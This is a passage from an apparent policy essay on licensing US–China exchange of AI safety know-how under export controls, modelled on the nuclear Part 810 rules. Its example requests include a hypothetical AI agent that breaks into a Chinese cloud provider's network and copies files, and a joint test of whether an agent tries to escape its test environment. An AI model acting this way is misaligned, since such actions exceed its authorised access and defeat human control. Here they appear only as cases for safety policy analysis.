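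Part 810 also has a rule for sharing equipment without the knowledge behind it. The Secretary can authorize enrichment projects abroad only if the recipient accepts the equipment under conditions that do not allow "unauthorized replication of the facilities" (Code of Federal Regulations). The nuclear rules thus allow such sharing even for enrichment, the technology they restrict most tightly. The AI equivalent is a test that an American company runs on its own computers, sending only the results to China. An AI licence that refused all code could still allow such tests.

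The nuclear precedent for listed firms is the bar on CGN, which covers safety help. The draft keeps a presumption of denial for most help to listed firms but makes an exception for warnings about the firms' own systems. It also keeps the existing exemption for standards work.

One practical reason not to copy the CGN bar in full is that some listed organizations work on AI safety. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes how the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence helped to launch a Chinese research network on AI development and safety in February 2025. The Commerce Department put the academy on the Entity List a month later. A bar on all help to listed organizations would stop Americans from helping some of the people most likely to want help.

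### Five requests under the draft

These examples assume that BIS has imposed the general restriction on unpublished AI know-how.

#### A warning about an agent incident in progress

An American company finds that one of its AI agents has entered a Chinese cloud provider's network and is copying files. The company wants to tell the provider which accounts the agent is using and how to lock it out. It can send the warning immediately by the emergency route, even if the provider is on the Entity List, because the provider can use the information to stop the harm but would learn almost nothing from it about building AI.

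Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, doubts that either government could currently assure the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack. This is one reason for the company to notify BIS quickly, so that US officials could contact Beijing through the planned incident channel while the engineers talk to each other.

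#### A test method for biological misuse

A Chinese developer might want to know whether its model would help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and ask an American company for its unpublished test. US officials would probably approve only part of the request. They would let the company share its scoring method and the score at which a developer should worry, but not the questions and model answers, which could themselves help someone make a weapon. The company could offer to run the full test on its own computers instead.

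Part 810 withdraws its authorizations when a sender knows or has reason to know that the recipient intends to use the help for a nuclear explosive. The draft licence would have a matching rule for biological weapons. If the developer kept asking for the test answers and showed no interest in its score, the company would have to stop helping.

#### Safety training code

The same developer asks for unpublished code that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests. Officials would probably deny the request after a case-by-case review, because the code works on other models, it may improve their general performance, and no one could detect its use in a model the developer kept private.

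If the licence were denied, the American company could still publish the code, and the developer could then download it legally. Part 810 also exempts published reactor information, but the exemption matters more for AI because developers and researchers often publish code. A denial would therefore mainly affect companies that want to keep their methods secret from competitors, and those companies have little reason to share them anyway.

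#### A joint evaluation at a US laboratory

Officials would probably approve a month-long visit by four Chinese researchers to an American government laboratory if the State Department sponsored it. The visitors would work with American staff to test whether an AI agent tries to escape from its test environment. The nuclear precedent is Part 810's general authorization for exchange programs that the State Department has approved. The laboratory could use a model with published weights, so that the visitors handled nothing secret and both sides could repeat the experiment at home.

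If a private company were the host, the request would go to case-by-case review, since the visitors might see unpublished work on the company's models. BIS would not need to decide on each visitor, because an exemption could cover everyone whom an approved laboratory had checked. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department made a similar exemption two weeks after its June letter to Anthropic, when it exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

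#### Help to a listed Chinese firm

Suppose a Chinese developer on the Entity List plans to publish the weights of a powerful model and asks an American company to help remove information about weapons from the training data. Officials would start from a presumption of denial and probably refuse the licence, because the developer is listed and is asking for more than a warning.

Refusing the licence may be the wrong decision for American safety, since people who want to attack the United States could download the model too. The case for approval is strong if the company can give advice without sharing a list of the dangerous material, and if outsiders can test the finished model. But an official who approved the licence would have to defend to Congress the decision to help a blacklisted firm, while refusing it would require no such defense.

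### Would a licence slow or chill exchange?

The draft licence, combined with the general restriction, would slow most of the exchange in these examples. Under the rules in force in December 2026, an ordinary Chinese firm could usually receive the warning, the test method and the training code without a licence, and the researchers could usually make their visit. Under the new arrangement, only the warning could be shared as quickly as before. The draft improves on current law mainly where the recipient is on the Entity List.

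Companies may also stop exchanges that remain legal, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it cut off its American customers along with the foreign ones (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). A company has much less reason to take a legal risk to share a test for free than to serve paying customers.

Companies are already unsure what BIS will do, and clear categories would reassure them, but BIS can publish those without requiring a licence. Supporters of the licence would have a better case if they dropped the general restriction and used the draft only for recipients and models that BIS already controls, because the licence would then speed up some exchanges without slowing any.

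### Would officials refuse to be safe?

Officials' incentives favour refusal. Congress will want to know who approved a method that later appears in a Chinese weapon, but probably nobody will ever trace an accident to an official's refusal to license advice that would have prevented it.

The political climate in 2026 strengthens this tendency. In April Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, urged a House panel on China to maintain export controls and close the loopholes (Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026)). He was talking about chips, but critics could easily describe a safety exception as another loophole. But the administration had loosened the rules for H200 chips three months earlier, so officials do not always choose the stricter option on China.

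The draft deals with this partly through its deadline, since an official who does not want to sign can let the 45 days pass. It also requires officials to write down the likely downsides of a refusal. Publishing decisions would help too. Part 810 allows the Energy Department to publish summaries of authorizations that may be of general interest, and to release copies of the Secretary's determinations about 30 days after a grant. If BIS did this routinely, later applicants and the officials who approved their requests could point to similar cases.

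Even with these measures, an administration that had firmly decided against helping China could deny every request before the deadline.

### Would China take part?

The American company would apply for the licence, so China would not have to apply for anything. But the company would need a willing recipient, and Chinese developers may not want to reveal their weaknesses to American competitors or wait while several US agencies examine their ownership.

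China might also accept help and offer nothing in return. Brookings argues that expert exchanges should not be a negotiation in which each side gives something up. This is convincing for warnings, because the sender usually benefits when the recipient stops an attack or repairs a flaw. It is less convincing for a valuable test method, but the licence could require the recipient to share its results, so that the American company would learn how well the test works on an unfamiliar model.

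The United States may learn something in any case. Former US officials argued in July 2026 that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). But Chinese officials can read the same argument, and it gives them a reason to disclose less.

### Could something simpler do the job?

A government-run program would avoid most of the licensing problem. Part 810 applies to "persons", which it defines to include government agencies "other than DOE" (Code of Federal Regulations). The Energy Department therefore does not need its own authorization, which helps explain how its laboratories could work with China for so long. An AI program could be set up the same way, with CAISI or the national laboratories running joint tests and exchanging results.

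The US government would have too little to share under such a licence, because companies hold most of the knowledge about AI incidents and safeguards. Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law specifically requires companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 does not require it either. The NRC could advise China on the AP1000 because it had already reviewed the design under its own legal powers, but no US agency has comparable knowledge of the leading AI models.

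A program also needs officials who can act on what the leaders agree. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and authorize further work, support from the two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". This is a serious concern on the American side because of CAISSI's condition in late 2026, and China has no single counterpart for CAISSI to work with.

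A safe harbor would help companies more. BIS would state in writing that defined types of exchange, such as incident warnings, test results, risk thresholds and explanations of published methods, are lawful. Companies could then make those exchanges without applying to BIS. BIS has given similar but limited assurance to "bona fide operators" of data centers, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

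The June letter departed from BIS's advisory opinions on remote access while those opinions were still on its website, so a company would be wise to want a firmer assurance than another opinion. If BIS wrote the safe harbor into the EAR, as it did with the standards exemption, officials would have to change the regulation to withdraw it.

A safe harbor that only confirmed existing law would not help listed firms, because sending them unpublished information requires a licence. BIS would have to create an exemption for those firms. It could start with warnings to a firm about its own systems, because refusing to allow these would be hardest to defend.

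Publication is the simplest option and requires no permission. It reaches listed firms and lets researchers everywhere look for mistakes. Under Part 810, technology can count as public once someone has prepared it for publication, so even nuclear experts can sometimes share work before it appears in print. Publication also supports private discussion. In March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum, a US organization, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare the two countries' rules for advanced AI, according to China Focus.

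But a company cannot safely publish a flaw that attackers could use the same day, or the answers to a test on biological weapons, so it needs a private way to share them. For an ordinary Chinese firm, a safe harbor would cover most of these cases and be faster than a licence. A joint test at a US laboratory would fit better in a government program, which could check the visitors and choose the model. A licence would then have a small role, covering listed firms that need more than a warning and any model that BIS decides to control.
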